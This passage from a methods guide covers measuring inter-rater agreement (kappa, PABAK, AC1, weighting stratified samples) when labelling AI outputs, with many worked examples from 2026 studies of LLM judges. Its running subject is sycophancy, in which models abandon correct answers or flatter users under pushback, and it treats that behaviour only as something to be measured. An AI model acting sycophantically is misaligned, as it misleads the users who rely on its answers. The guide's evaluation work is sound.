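| Time of each label | Look for drift, and check that the label came before the adjudication |
| Rule-book version | Separate agreement under the old wording from agreement under the new |
| Final label | Recompute the reported rate and see how far adjudication moved it |
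| Adjudicator | See whether one person's rulings consistently favour one rater |
| Reason | Find the part of the rule that caused the dispute, and challenge the ruling |

A script can fill in most of the fields, so the raters need to enter only their labels and the adjudicator only a ruling and a reason.

Zhao's advice to log an LLM judge's version and settings applies to this record too. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) used LLM judging to score 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models for sycophancy on a five-point scale, but can't be sure the same judge scored them all. One script switched to a fallback model when the main judge's quota ran out, another used a different judge from the start, and neither logged which model scored each response. Keough searched the scores for signs of a switch and found none, but rightly calls this weak evidence.

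The judge's individual votes could be recovered for 99.8% of responses. Keough had stored only the mean and standard deviation of the three whole-number votes per response, but in those cases the two numbers determine the votes exactly.

### A kappa that nobody could reproduce

Keough's study also had five people rate 73 of the responses. The first version of the paper reported a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 for three of them as confirmation that the construct was well defined. Keough has since withdrawn the figure. None of the rater groupings Keough tried reproduces it from the released data, and the project's own statistical report records that the calculation failed. The figure seems to be left over from an early draft, which based it on 18 responses and three raters after excluding a fourth who agreed with no one.

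These values replaced it:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, average of nine rater pairs | 0.58 |
| Yes-or-no verdict, average of all ten pairs | 0.52 |
| The two main raters, on 50 shared responses | 0.54 |
| All five raters, on the responses they all rated | 0.31 |
| Five-point severity score, average of all ten pairs | 0.21 |

(The tenth pair includes a rater who gave all 18 shared responses the same label.)

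The last row matters most because the paper is about how severe sycophancy is, and its raters barely agreed on that. Keough picked responses that had split the judge's votes, so people might agree more on ordinary ones. But the panel consisted of Keough, three family members and one other person, so it wasn't an independent check.

Keough could correct the record because the raters' separate labels still existed. A file containing only the consensus would have left 0.71 standing.

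### Rebuilding labels that nobody saved

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 118 papers on protecting retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Thirty-two annotators worked in pairs, and both members of a pair coded the same 34 fields for each paper. The released file has a row for each of the 8,024 labels, but the team reconstructed many of these rows using a log of disagreements. Where the log had no entry for a pair of labels, the team filled in both with the consensus label.

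Treating a missing log entry as proof of agreement can hide disagreements. An annotator might have changed a label after a quick chat, or nobody might have logged a small difference. Each such case counts as a match, so these errors always raise measured agreement.

For the survey's most important field, the kind of protection each paper measured, agreement was 89.8% and kappa was 0.867, based on 12 logged disagreements among 118 papers. If six more disagreements had gone unlogged, agreement would have been 84.7% and kappa about 0.80, assuming the same chance agreement. With twelve unlogged disagreements, kappa would have been about 0.73. The actual number is unknown and could be zero. The survey's script reproduces 0.867 from the released file, but it can't check whether every disagreement was logged.

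Kappa is 1.00 for the fifteen free-text fields, where annotators wrote rationales or noted where they had found the evidence. Two people writing a rationale separately will almost never choose the same words, so perfect agreement here means that the file contains one agreed text, entered twice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but the survey's main text still gives a median kappa of 0.94 across all the released fields. The median for the 14 strictly categorical fields is 0.87.

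In their audit of leaderboards, Yang and colleagues counted missing evidence as "unknown", never as a clean result. A team that has lost its original labels can do the same by marking every rebuilt entry and describing the resulting kappa as a probable upper limit. It can also have two new people label a fresh sample separately, which measures their agreement but can't restore the lost labels.

### Who settles a dispute

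Resolving disagreements through discussion between the two raters takes the fewest resources. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a study of students' conversations with language models, two authors coded separately, calculated their percentage agreement, and then discussed their disagreements using the transcripts until they agreed on everything. No case took more than two rounds. Discussion works well when one rater has missed a sentence, but less well when one rater is senior or designed the study, because the other may give way without being persuaded.

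Readers can detect this from the original labels. If the final label follows the first rater in 11 of the running example's 12 disputes, the "consensus of two raters" is the first rater's file with one change. That could be fair if the first rater was right each time, but readers should be able to see the pattern and check the reasons for it.

A third rater can settle disagreements without a contest between the first two. It is safest for this person to label the disputed responses before seeing the earlier labels or any arguments for them, which for a yes-or-no label amounts to a majority vote. The third rater should also be free to abstain. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) used expert answers about cancer patients' records as its reference. The experts agreed directly on 326 of 500 items, adjudication settled 143, and the study excluded 31 because both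 experts or the adjudicator had abstained. Leaving out the hardest items makes the remaining set easier, so it helps that the paper reports all three counts and the kappas from before adjudication.

Some teams use a model as the adjudicator. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three LLM coders from different companies gave identical codes to 445 of 756 student answers without flagging any doubt. Claude Fable 5 ruled on the other 311 after being given the codebook and each coder's reasons. To check for favouritism, the team compared the rulings with each coder's original codes. Average overlap was 0.68 for the coder from Claude's own company, Anthropic, 0.77 for Google's and 0.81 for OpenAI's. The lower overlap with Anthropic's coder is some reassurance, but that coder may have made more mistakes, which could hide a mild preference for it.

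Having a senior author decide everything gives the most consistent labels, because one person applies one reading throughout, but it also makes the labels depend on that reading. Parikh's rulings added 113 codes to the human labels, and at least three of the six LLM coders had already proposed 112 of them. The resulting labels matched the LLM majority closely, at 0.83, but Parikh acknowledges that this figure is partly circular.

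LLM judges are often scored against labels that annotators have settled by discussion, and that score needs to be kept separate from the agreement between annotators. In *When Patients Cut In* (2026), two annotators agreed on 55 of 60 trials (kappa 0.83) and settled the other five by discussion. The judge then matched the settled labels on 58 trials (kappa 0.93). The paper reports both figures; the second alone would not show that the annotators had disagreed.

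### Errors that nobody disputes

If the team relabels only the disputed responses, none of these methods can catch a mistake that both raters made. In the running example, both raters labelled 176 responses "no". If 5% of those labels were wrong, both raters missed about nine cases, half as many as the 18 that each of them reported.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, checked for such errors. They tested whether GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as tutors, would abandon a correct explanation when a student pushed back. The same two models also judged the 4,529 replies and disagreed on 530. The two authors discussed each disagreement and labelled 520 of these replies sycophantic and 10 acceptable. They then reviewed 100 randomly chosen replies on which the judges had agreed. Two were unusable, and the authors changed ten of the other 98 from acceptable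 to sycophantic.

The audit covered only 98 of about 4,000 replies on which the judges agreed, and it overturned ten labels that a review of disputes alone would have missed. The paper's results include those ten corrections. If the 98 replies are typical, both judges missed roughly 400 sycophantic replies, and the overall rate is about 23%, compared with the 14.1% that the paper reports. Because this estimate rests on only ten overturned labels, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 30%. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that disagreement between judges understates the uncertainty, but they don't adjust the rate.

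The authors may also be stricter than most readers. They resolved 98% of the disputes as sycophantic, and their paper argues that such replies are a safety risk. An outside adjudicator could help, especially if disputed and agreed replies were shuffled together so that the adjudicator couldn't tell which were which. The team could then use the sampling weights to estimate the number of errors among all the agreed replies from those found in the sample.

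People share misreadings as well, and more discussion among the coders of teachers' messages in Liu and colleagues' study would probably have strengthened theirs.

### Whether discussion improves the labels

Many researchers dislike reporting the kappa from before discussion because they think it understates the quality of their data. Raters overlook things, and discussing a disputed response often turns up a passage that settles the disagreement. These researchers therefore consider the labels after discussion better, and think a low kappa from before it reflects only draft labels.

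Parikh has some evidence for this. The rulings added most to two codes, for naming the user's feelings and for warning the user. Kappa between Parikh's labels and those of another human coder rose from 0.33 to 0.83 on the first and from 0.26 to 0.80 on the second. Parikh had finished revising before this coder began, and the coder never saw the LLM coders' suggestions, so the revised labels seem to have moved towards an independent reading. But the coder wasn't fully independent, because Parikh had trained them for about 45 minutes and may have passed on the revised reading. Discussion also doesn't always improve agreement, as the policy meeting in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* left kappa unchanged.

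A team can still compute kappa before adjudication and use the adjudicated labels for its main result. It can freeze the raters' files, report the kappa of 0.63, and then discuss all 12 disputes. The frozen files also let the team test whether the discussion improved the labels. It can show an outside expert the original and final labels for each changed response, in random order and without saying which is which, and count how often the expert prefers the final one.

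## Which coefficient to use when the behaviour is rare

After freezing the raters' original labels, a team still has to choose a coefficient. When the behaviour is rare, that choice can determine whether agreement looks middling or excellent. In the running example, kappa is 0.63, while two popular alternatives, PABAK and AC1, are 0.88 and 0.93 for the same labels.

### The complaint about kappa

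In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti published two papers, still cited today, on what they called the paradoxes of kappa. The best-known paradox is that two raters can agree on nearly every item and still get a low kappa if one label is much more common than the other.

Every case in the table below has 200 responses and 94% raw agreement. Each rater marks yes on six responses that the other marks no, and only the number of responses both mark yes changes.

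| Shared yeses | Each rater's yes rate | κ | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | 50% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 44 | 25% | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 12 (running example) | 9% | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 5% | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 3% | −0.03 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Kappa equals 1 minus the number of disagreements divided by the number expected by chance. Every row has 12 disagreements. When each rater says yes half the time, chance would produce 100, so kappa is 0.88. In the running example chance would produce about 33, and in the bottom row slightly fewer than 12, which makes kappa negative.

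Critics think this is unfair to the raters, who disagree equally often in every row. It is also odd for safety research, where a well-behaved model tends to lower the raters' kappa because it produces few positives.

### Two replacements

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, in 1993. It sets chance agreement at 0.5 for every yes-or-no label:

$$\text{PABAK} = \frac{p_o - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p_o - 1 = 2 \times 0.94 - 1 = 0.88$$

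PABAK is therefore raw agreement, rescaled. It matches the kappa in the top row because it equals the kappa the raters would get if the two labels were equally common and raw agreement stayed the same. James describes the same formula under an older name, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, and warns that its use is limited because it doesn't account for uneven labels.

The statistician Kilem Gwet introduced AC1 in 2001 and developed it in a 2008 paper. It averages the two raters' yes rates to get π, which is 0.09 in the running example, and calculates chance agreement from that:

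$$p_e = 2\pi(1-\pi) = 2 \times 0.09 \times 0.91 = 0.1638$$

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.94 - 0.1638}{1 - 0.1638} \approx 0.93$$

Gwet assumed that raters guess only when they find an item hard, and that half of those guesses match. The AC1 formula estimates the share of guesses as 4π(1 − π), which is 100% when the labels split evenly and close to zero when one label dominates. Using it means assuming that labelling is easy when the behaviour is rare. That is doubtful for sycophancy, because a model that seldom gives in may do so subtly. In the bottom row of the table, AC1 is 0.94 even though the raters never both label the same output as showing the behaviour.

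Several 2026 papers nevertheless prefer these coefficients. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic guidance that language models give to Indian users, reports only PABAK for its translation checks and deliberately omits kappa. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media posts to track harms from AI, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1. It describes kappa as deflated and relies on the other two as evidence of strong reliability. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulations, treats a PABAK of 0.70 as strong agreement between an LLM judge and people.

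### Raters who ignore the responses

Suppose that two raters never read the responses and each says yes to a random 9% of them. They will agree on 83.62% of the responses, which is the chance agreement in the running example. The coefficients come out as follows:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.8362 - 0.8362}{1 - 0.8362} = 0$$

$$\text{PABAK} = 2 \times 0.8362 - 1 \approx 0.67$$

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.8362 - 0.1638}{1 - 0.1638} \approx 0.80$$

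If two raters each said yes independently and at random to 9% of outputs, their expected PABAK would be 0.67, which is "substantial" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale that *RupeeBias* applies to PABAK. At 5%, it would be 0.81, or "almost perfect". *Reading Between The Lines* sensibly requires support from another chance-corrected coefficient when PABAK is between 0.60 and 0.69. But if that coefficient were AC1, the raters at 9% would still pass, with an AC1 of 0.80. At 8%, their PABAK would be 0.71 and they wouldn't need a second coefficient. A high PABAK or AC1 therefore doesn't rule out guessing, though none of this suggests that the raters in these papers guessed.

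Researchers can adjust either coefficient by subtracting the random raters' score and dividing by the largest possible improvement over that score. In the running example, this gives (0.88 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67) for PABAK and (0.93 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) for AC1. With unrounded inputs, both equal 0.63, which is kappa, and the same calculation turns either coefficient into kappa for any two-rater table. The dispute is therefore about what kind of guessing should score zero.

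A check on whether raters can pick out a rare behaviour should give no credit to an annotator who usually guesses "no" and occasionally guesses "yes". Of kappa, PABAK and AC1, only kappa gives no credit for this. Supporters of PABAK and AC1 can reply that nobody labels this way, and that raters deserve some credit for knowing that the behaviour is rare. But after a few dozen responses, a bored annotator knows that "no" is usually right and can get by with guessing like this. All three coefficients give a score of zero to raters who flip coins, but that is a less realistic failure for behavioural labels.

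### What a low kappa means

*Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reports Vach and Gerke's 2023 objection to AC1. They argued that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model, so AC1 measures something else rather than giving a better estimate of the same thing. On this view, a low kappa for a rare behaviour is a correct result, because the raters have shown little ability to pick out positives.

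The review also cites a 2022 simulation study by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, who recommend AC1 for small samples with uneven labels because it often varies less between samples than several versions of kappa. This stability is useful if AC1 measures what the team wants to know, but the random raters would also get a fairly stable AC1, close to 0.80 in every large sample.

Kappa also depends on more than the raters' skill. In the next table, the same two raters label three sets of responses. Each rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 on every set, and the raters make their errors independently.

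| True rate of the behaviour | Raw agreement | κ | PABAK | AC1 | Share of a rater's yeses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 96% |
| 8% | 92% | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 70% |
| 2% | 94% | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 35% |

As critics point out, kappa falls as the behaviour gets rarer, even though the raters are just as good. The labels also become less trustworthy, because at a true rate of 2% nearly two-thirds of the yeses are false alarms, yet PABAK and AC1 rise. The table also shows a weakness in PABAK's adjustment for prevalence. At a true rate of 8% PABAK is 0.84, but the same raters have a kappa of only 0.61 when the behaviour is common, because they agree less often when there are more positives to miss.

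When there are almost no positives, no coefficient can show whether raters recognise them. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) had five LLM judges decide whether prompts asked for code or for knowledge, and in one source dataset the majority chose "code" for 1,993 of 1,995 prompts. The paper reasonably calls kappa uninformative for that dataset, but the judges' average agreement of 92.5% is just as uninformative about whether they can recognise a request for knowledge.

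### A preregistered attempt to use both kinds

*Benchmark Contamination* tried to separate rarity from unreliability with rules that its team registered before coding began. The study labels documents rather than model responses, but the statistical problem is the same. Two coders from outside the team read system cards, benchmark papers and third-party evaluation reports. For each document, they coded eight items about one test of a model, mostly about whether the model could have had access to the answers. They coded each item as 2 if the document stated it fully, 1 if partially, 0 if not at all, or "not applicable".

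Because the codes are ordered, the team used weighted kappa and AC2, a version of AC1 that also gives partial credit for near misses. If the two differed by more than 0.2, the team had to name the dominant code responsible. An AC2 below 0.6 counted as poor agreement unless the category was rare. These are the results for the 29 documents in the main round:

| What the document might disclose | Same code | Weighted κ | AC2 |
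|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for subgroups of the test | 45% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| How the model was run, including attempts and budget | 48% | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Checks for test items in the training data | 69% | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Whether the items' source material was public | 79% | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Training cutoff compared with the items' dates | 83% | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Performance on altered versions of the items | 79% | 0.00 | 0.77 |
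| Whether the model could find answers during the test | 55% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Whether others could regenerate the test | 59% | 0.35 | 0.69 |

The rule about differences did not distinguish between the labels, because all eight gaps exceed 0.2. Subgroup scores and access to answers during the test are unreliable by the AC2 threshold, and kappa is also low for both. For source material, training cutoffs and altered items, the coders nearly always recorded 0. The team calls these three "untested rather than reliable", which describes them better than the low kappas or the high AC2s alone.

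The team describes the remaining three as reliable enough for outsiders to code, which is generous for the question of how the model was run. Its AC2 of 0.63 passes the registered rule, but the coders chose the same code for only 48% of the documents, and the interval for kappa runs from −0.10 to 0.32.

One coder relabelled five documents and reached a weighted kappa of 0.84 with their own earlier codes, although the plan had required both coders to do this. The 0.84 presumably pools all eight variables, since five documents are too few for separate kappas. If so, it is more comparable to the two coders' pooled kappa of 0.46 than to the values in the table.

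That pooled kappa needs care too, because it is higher than the kappa for any single variable. With partial credit, observed agreement is 0.759 whether the team pools the variables or averages them, but expected agreement falls from 0.693 to 0.554:

$$\frac{0.759 - 0.693}{1 - 0.693} \approx 0.21 \qquad \frac{0.759 - 0.554}{1 - 0.554} \approx 0.46$$

Pooling credits coders for knowing that some disclosures are rarer than others, which they could know without reading a particular document carefully. So the team treats the separate values as its result.

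Researchers can make the same mistake in sycophancy studies by pooling conditions. Two raters might know which prompts put pressure on the model but read none of the responses. If they say yes at random to half the responses to those prompts and to 2% of an equal number of other responses, kappa is 0 within each condition but 0.30 when the conditions are pooled.

### One transcript in nineteen

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied spoken conversations between people and GPT-4o about feminism. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled each conversation as sycophantic or not, and the lead researcher labelled 19 of them for comparison. They agreed on 18 (94.7%), with a kappa of 0.64 and a PABAK of 0.90. The kappa is almost the same as in the running example, but here sycophancy was the common label and "not sycophantic" the rare one. The reported figures imply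 these counts:

| | Judge: sycophantic | Judge: not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| **Researcher: sycophantic** | 17 | 1 |
| **Researcher: not sycophantic** | 0 | 1 |

The kappa of 0.64 depends on the one transcript that the judge and the first human coder both marked "not sycophantic". If the judge had called it sycophantic, kappa would have been −0.06, while PABAK would have fallen only to 0.79. A second human coder called all 19 transcripts sycophantic, including the two that the judge had marked "not sycophantic".

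The study's comparison depends on the rare label, non-sycophantic. The judge found sycophancy in 98% of conversations where GPT-4o had no assigned position and in about 87% where it had one. That leaves roughly 40 non-sycophantic conversations out of 452, only three of them from the group with no assigned position. Frantzi and colleagues describe the agreement on sycophancy as substantial, and it is good for the common label. Their evidence for the rare label is two conversations that the judge labelled non-sycophantic, and the first researcher agreed with the judge on one of them.

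If the judge had labelled every transcript sycophantic, it would still have agreed with the researcher on 18 of the 19, and PABAK would still have been 0.90. The judge did mark every transcript yes for "validation", meaning enthusiastic praise of the user's point. Agreement was also 94.7% and PABAK 0.90, but kappa was 0.

### When the coefficient changes the ranking

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports both kappa and PABAK for labels of model responses. Ten physicians marked answers from five language models as correct or incorrect. On average, pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of answers from Gemma 3 4B, which was right only 13.6% of the time, and on 82.9% of answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. The smaller model's answers were much easier to label consistently by PABAK (0.78 against 0.66)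 but slightly harder by kappa (0.62 against 0.66).

The choice of coefficient also affects which LLM judge seems able to replace a physician. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a higher kappa than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.602 against 0.595) but a lower PABAK (0.659 against 0.672). Flash-Lite's interval overlapped the physicians' interval only on kappa, and Flash's overlapped it only on raw agreement and PABAK. These differences are far too small to show that either judge is better, and Philipp and colleagues warn that overlapping intervals don't establish equivalence. But a team that picked its coefficient after seeing the results could present either model as comparable to a physician.

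### Ordered labels and more than two categories

For an ordered scale such as "none", "mild" and "severe", ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. Weighted kappa gives each pair of labels a penalty that grows with the distance between them:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed penalty}}{\text{average penalty expected by chance}}$$

Linear weights penalise a disagreement between "none" and "severe" twice as much as one between "none" and "mild". Quadratic weights penalise it four times as much, so near misses matter less. Researchers should choose the weights in advance, with their use of the scores in mind. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), all the disagreements about how easily people could access and deploy a model were between levels 2 and 3, and the quadratic kappa was 0.91. That kappa is reassuring for average scores, but less so for counting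 the models that reach level 3.

Weighting kappa doesn't remove the effect of prevalence. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI-generated summaries of legal reasoning, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for the form of the summaries, although two annotators gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. The paper attributes this to the kappa paradox and prefers AC2. The same figures would result if both annotators gave 11 of 14 summaries the top mark and only one of them took a point off each of the other three. They would agree that the summaries were generally good, but never on which one was worse. Three disagreements are weak evidence, but a negative kappa would describe them accurately.

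When a label has more than two unordered categories, it helps to compute agreement for each category against all the others. A single kappa can be fairly high because raters agree on the common categories, even if they never agree on the rare one that the study is about. Unused categories also inflate PABAK, because it sets chance agreement at 1 divided by the number of categories. If the team in the running example added an "unclear" option that nobody used, PABAK would rise from 0.88 to 0.91, while kappa would stay the same.

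### What to report

A report on a yes-or-no label should start with the four counts, because readers can compute every coefficient in this section from them. Kappa and the positive and negative agreement can follow in the same sentence: "Both raters said yes to 12 responses, only the first to 6, only the second to 6 and neither to 176 (κ = 0.63; positive agreement 0.67; negative agreement 0.97)." Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended separate agreement figures for the two labels in the second of their 1990 papers, but people who cite the paradoxes often overlook it.

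The counts also show differences between raters that the coefficients hide. Suppose all 12 disputed yeses in the running example came from the first rater. The raters would then report rates of 12% and 6%, a difference large enough to change a study's conclusion. PABAK, AC1 and both agreement figures would not change, and kappa would rise slightly, from 0.634 to 0.638. Statisticians call this rise in kappa the bias effect, and it can be larger when agreement is poor. If two raters agree on 50 yeses and 70 noes but disagree on the other 80 responses, kappa is 0.19 when each rater says yes to 40 of the 80, and 0.30 when the first rater says yes to all of them.

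A team that wants a second coefficient should name it before labelling starts and report it with the score that random raters with the same yes rates would get. "AC1 = 0.93 (random raters: 0.80)" is much harder to misread than 0.93 alone. AC1 and PABAK are poor choices for a pass/fail threshold when the behaviour is rare, because raters can pass without recognising it. A threshold on kappa or on agreement for the rare label avoids this, provided the sample contains enough cases of the behaviour.

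How much a low kappa matters depends on the study's claim. In the bottom row of the first table, each rater finds the behaviour in only 3% of responses, and they never agree on a positive, so together they flag 6%. These results support a claim that the model rarely gives in, unless both raters missed the same cases. They don't support claims about which responses show the behaviour, or comparisons between models that rest on a few positive labels.

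Teams can also check whether a low kappa comes from rarity or poor labelling by having the raters label additional likely positives, mixed with likely negatives. If the raters mostly agree on which responses show the behaviour, the original sample probably had too few positive cases to reveal that agreement. If they still disagree, switching to PABAK or AC1 would only have hidden the labelling problem.

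## Which responses to relabel

Adding likely positives to a sample gives raters more chances to recognise a rare behaviour, but it also changes what kappa measures. Suppose a first rater has labelled 2,000 responses and the team can get a second label for only 200 of them. The team can draw the 200 at random or choose a mix of likely positives and other responses.

In a simple random draw, every response has the same chance of selection, so kappa estimates, without adjustment, the agreement the raters would reach on all 2,000. The drawback is that the sample may contain few positives, as in the running example. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) coded survey answers for signs that people had already made up their minds. In 100 random answers, their two human raters found 9 and 13 positives. Kappa between the LLM coder and one of the humans was 0.71, with a 95% interval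 from 0.39 to 0.93.

Stratified selection avoids this by dividing the responses into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number from each. The most common strata are the first rater's yes and no labels. This suits teams that want to correct a rate for label error, but teams that require a minimum kappa have to be more careful.

### Why balancing changes kappa

Suppose half of the sample consists of responses the first rater marked yes. Let *a* be the share of those that the second rater also marks yes, and *b* the share of the first rater's noes that the second rater marks yes. The raters agree on a share *a* of one half and 1 − *b* of the other:

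$$p_o = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - b)$$

Chance agreement is exactly one half, whatever the second rater's overall yes rate *q*:

$$p_e = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Kappa then reduces to a subtraction:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{1}{2}} = a - b$$

In a balanced sample, kappa is therefore the second rater's yes rate among the first rater's yeses, minus their yes rate among the noes. This can differ a good deal from kappa in a random sample. Here are 200 random responses in which the second rater is the more lenient one:

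| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First rater: yes** | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| **First rater: no** | 12 | 170 | 182 |
| **Total** | 27 | 173 | 200 |

On the random sample, observed agreement is 0.925 and chance agreement is 0.799, so kappa is 0.63. The second rater says yes to 15 of the first rater's 18 yeses (83.3%) and to 12 of the 182 noes (6.6%). If those rates hold in a balanced sample, kappa would be 0.833 − 0.066 = 0.77. With a threshold of 0.70, the label would then pass on the balanced sample despite failing on the random one, with the same raters and rule. Most of the disagreements are among the first rater's noes, which balancing cuts from 91% of the sample to 50%.

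The effect reverses when the second rater is stricter. If the two raters are swapped, 12 responses are yes for the first only and 3 for the second only. Kappa on the random sample is still 0.63, because it is symmetric in the two raters, but balancing on the first rater's labels now gives 15/27 − 3/173, or 0.54.

When the first rater says yes to fewer than half of the responses, balancing the sample on the first rater's labels raises kappa if the second rater says yes more often than the first, and lowers it if the second rater says yes less often. In the running example, both raters say yes equally often, and kappa is 0.63 with or without balancing.

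With more than two categories, drawing equal numbers of responses from each of the first rater's *k* categories fixes chance agreement at 1/*k*. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a study of how language models invent facts about their users, sampled 100 claims from each of the four classes assigned by its LLM judge. The judge's accuracy against human labels was 89.8%, which gives the kappa the paper reports, (0.898 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.86. Because chance agreement is fixed, this kappa is just a rescaling of raw agreement, and it would probably be different for claims sampled in their natural proportions. Equal sampling does suit the paper's stated purpose of comparing how often the judge was right in each class.

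### Weighting the table back

A team can recover an estimate for the whole collection if it knows each response's chance of selection. Suppose the first rater said yes to 180 of the 2,000 responses and no to 1,820, and the team drew 100 from each group. A yes had a 100/180 chance of selection, so each one in the sample stands for 1.8 responses. A no had a 100/1,820 chance, so each stands for 18.2. With roughly the rates from the table above, the result would be:

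| First rater, second rater | In the sample | Weight | Estimated number among 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 83 | 1.8 | 149.4 |
| Yes, no | 17 | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| No, yes | 7 | 18.2 | 127.4 |
| No, no | 93 | 18.2 | 1,692.6 |

Kappa comes from the last column in the usual way. Observed agreement is (149.4 + 1,692.6)/2,000 = 0.921. The second rater's estimated yes rate is 276.8/2,000 = 0.138, so chance agreement is 0.797:

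$$\kappa = \frac{0.921 - 0.797}{1 - 0.797} \approx 0.61$$

The unweighted sample would have given 0.76. Averaging the kappas of the two strata would not work, because the first rater used only one label in each stratum, which makes both kappas zero.

*On the agreement between bibliometrics and peer review* (Baccini, Barabesi and De Nicolao, 2020) sets out this method for kappa in general, including how to compute a bootstrap interval. The method works for any strata as long as every response had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Weighting matters little when those chances are similar. In *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), which compared human and LLM labels for 240 news articles, weighting moved raw agreement only from 78.8% to 81%.

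### A few noes carry most of the uncertainty

Large weights make the estimate sensitive to a few labels. If the second rater had said yes to 8 of the 100 sampled noes instead of 7, the weighted kappa would fall from 0.61 to 0.58. If the second rater had said yes to one fewer of the 100 sampled yeses, it would fall by less than 0.01.

Seven out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. With the other stratum held fixed, kappa is 0.75 at the low end of that range and 0.44 at the high end. Varying the 83 out of 100 over its own compatible range moves kappa only between 0.56 and 0.65.

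An even split is therefore a poor way to estimate kappa for the whole collection. In this example, the standard error is about 0.09 for a random draw of 200 responses, 0.08 for a weighted draw of 100 yeses and 100 noes, and 0.07 for a weighted draw of about 45 yeses and 155 noes. The best split depends on rates the team doesn't know beforehand, but with a rare behaviour it will usually include more noes than yeses.

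### Identity claims on Moltbook

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, looked for "strong identity claims" in posts on Moltbook, a social platform used mostly by AI agents. A post makes a strong claim if it speaks for AI agents as a group and does at least two further things, such as contrasting agents with humans or asserting what agents are owed. Qwen3.5-397B labelled 5.7% of the posts as making strong claims. Claude Sonnet then relabelled 50 of Qwen's positives and 50 of its negatives without seeing Qwen's labels. Cha and Kim chose the even split because 100 random posts would have included only about six positives.

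Claude skipped three posts. It confirmed 19 of the 50 positives and added none, which implies these counts:

| | Claude: strong claim | Claude: no strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen: strong claim** | 19 | 31 |
| **Qwen: no strong claim** | 0 | 47 |

Kappa is 0.37 in the balanced sample, and Cha and Kim warn that this is not an estimate for the whole population of posts. They don't give a reweighted figure, but their counts are enough to calculate one. At 5.7% prevalence, both models would label 0.057 × 0.38 = 2.2% of posts "yes", and only Qwen would label another 3.5% "yes". Observed agreement would be 0.965 and chance agreement 0.924, so kappa would be about 0.54. Balancing lowered kappa here because Claude labelled fewer posts "yes" than Qwen did.

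The 0.54 is uncertain, though, because it assumes that Claude would never find a strong claim among Qwen's negatives. Claude found none in the 47 it checked, but that doesn't rule out a true rate of 6%, at which the reweighted kappa would be about 0.27. A single yes among the 47 would have lowered the kappa from 0.54 to 0.41. The sample shows fairly clearly that Claude rejects most of Qwen's positives, but it can't establish how well the two agree across Moltbook.

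Cha and Kim suggest Krippendorff's alpha as a further check because it is less sensitive to prevalence. Alpha is about 0.31 on the same counts and, like kappa, needs reweighting.

Other results from a stratified sample need weights too. Cha and Kim checked their findings by comparing sampled posts about legal events with sampled posts about no event. The odds of a strong claim were 5.9 times higher for legal posts by Qwen's labels and 3.0 times higher by Claude's. But 31 of the 78 posts that Claude marked negative (about 40%) were Qwen's positives, whereas the share across all posts would be nearer 4%. Qwen's positives were disproportionately about legal events, so legal posts are overrepresented among Claude's negatives in the sample, and the figure of 3.0 is probably too low.

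### When the selected positives are too easy

Ashkinaze and colleagues wanted both a corpus estimate and enough positives, so they added 100 answers to their 100 random ones. An early version of the LLM coder's prompt had marked 55 of the added answers positive and 45 negative. The team then reported kappa for all 200 and for the random 100 alone:

| Pair | All 200 | Random 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The two human raters | 0.83 | 0.80 |
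| LLM and rater A | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| LLM and rater B | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Agreement between the humans hardly changes, but agreement with the LLM drops. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that choosing answers by an LLM label can inflate agreement with the LLM, and that kappa also falls when positives are rare.

The published totals suggest that rarity is not the whole explanation. Rater A confirmed 7 of the LLM's 10 yeses in the random half and all 51 in the added half, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. The early and final versions of the prompt had presumably both flagged most of the 51, and an answer that both versions flag is probably a clear case.

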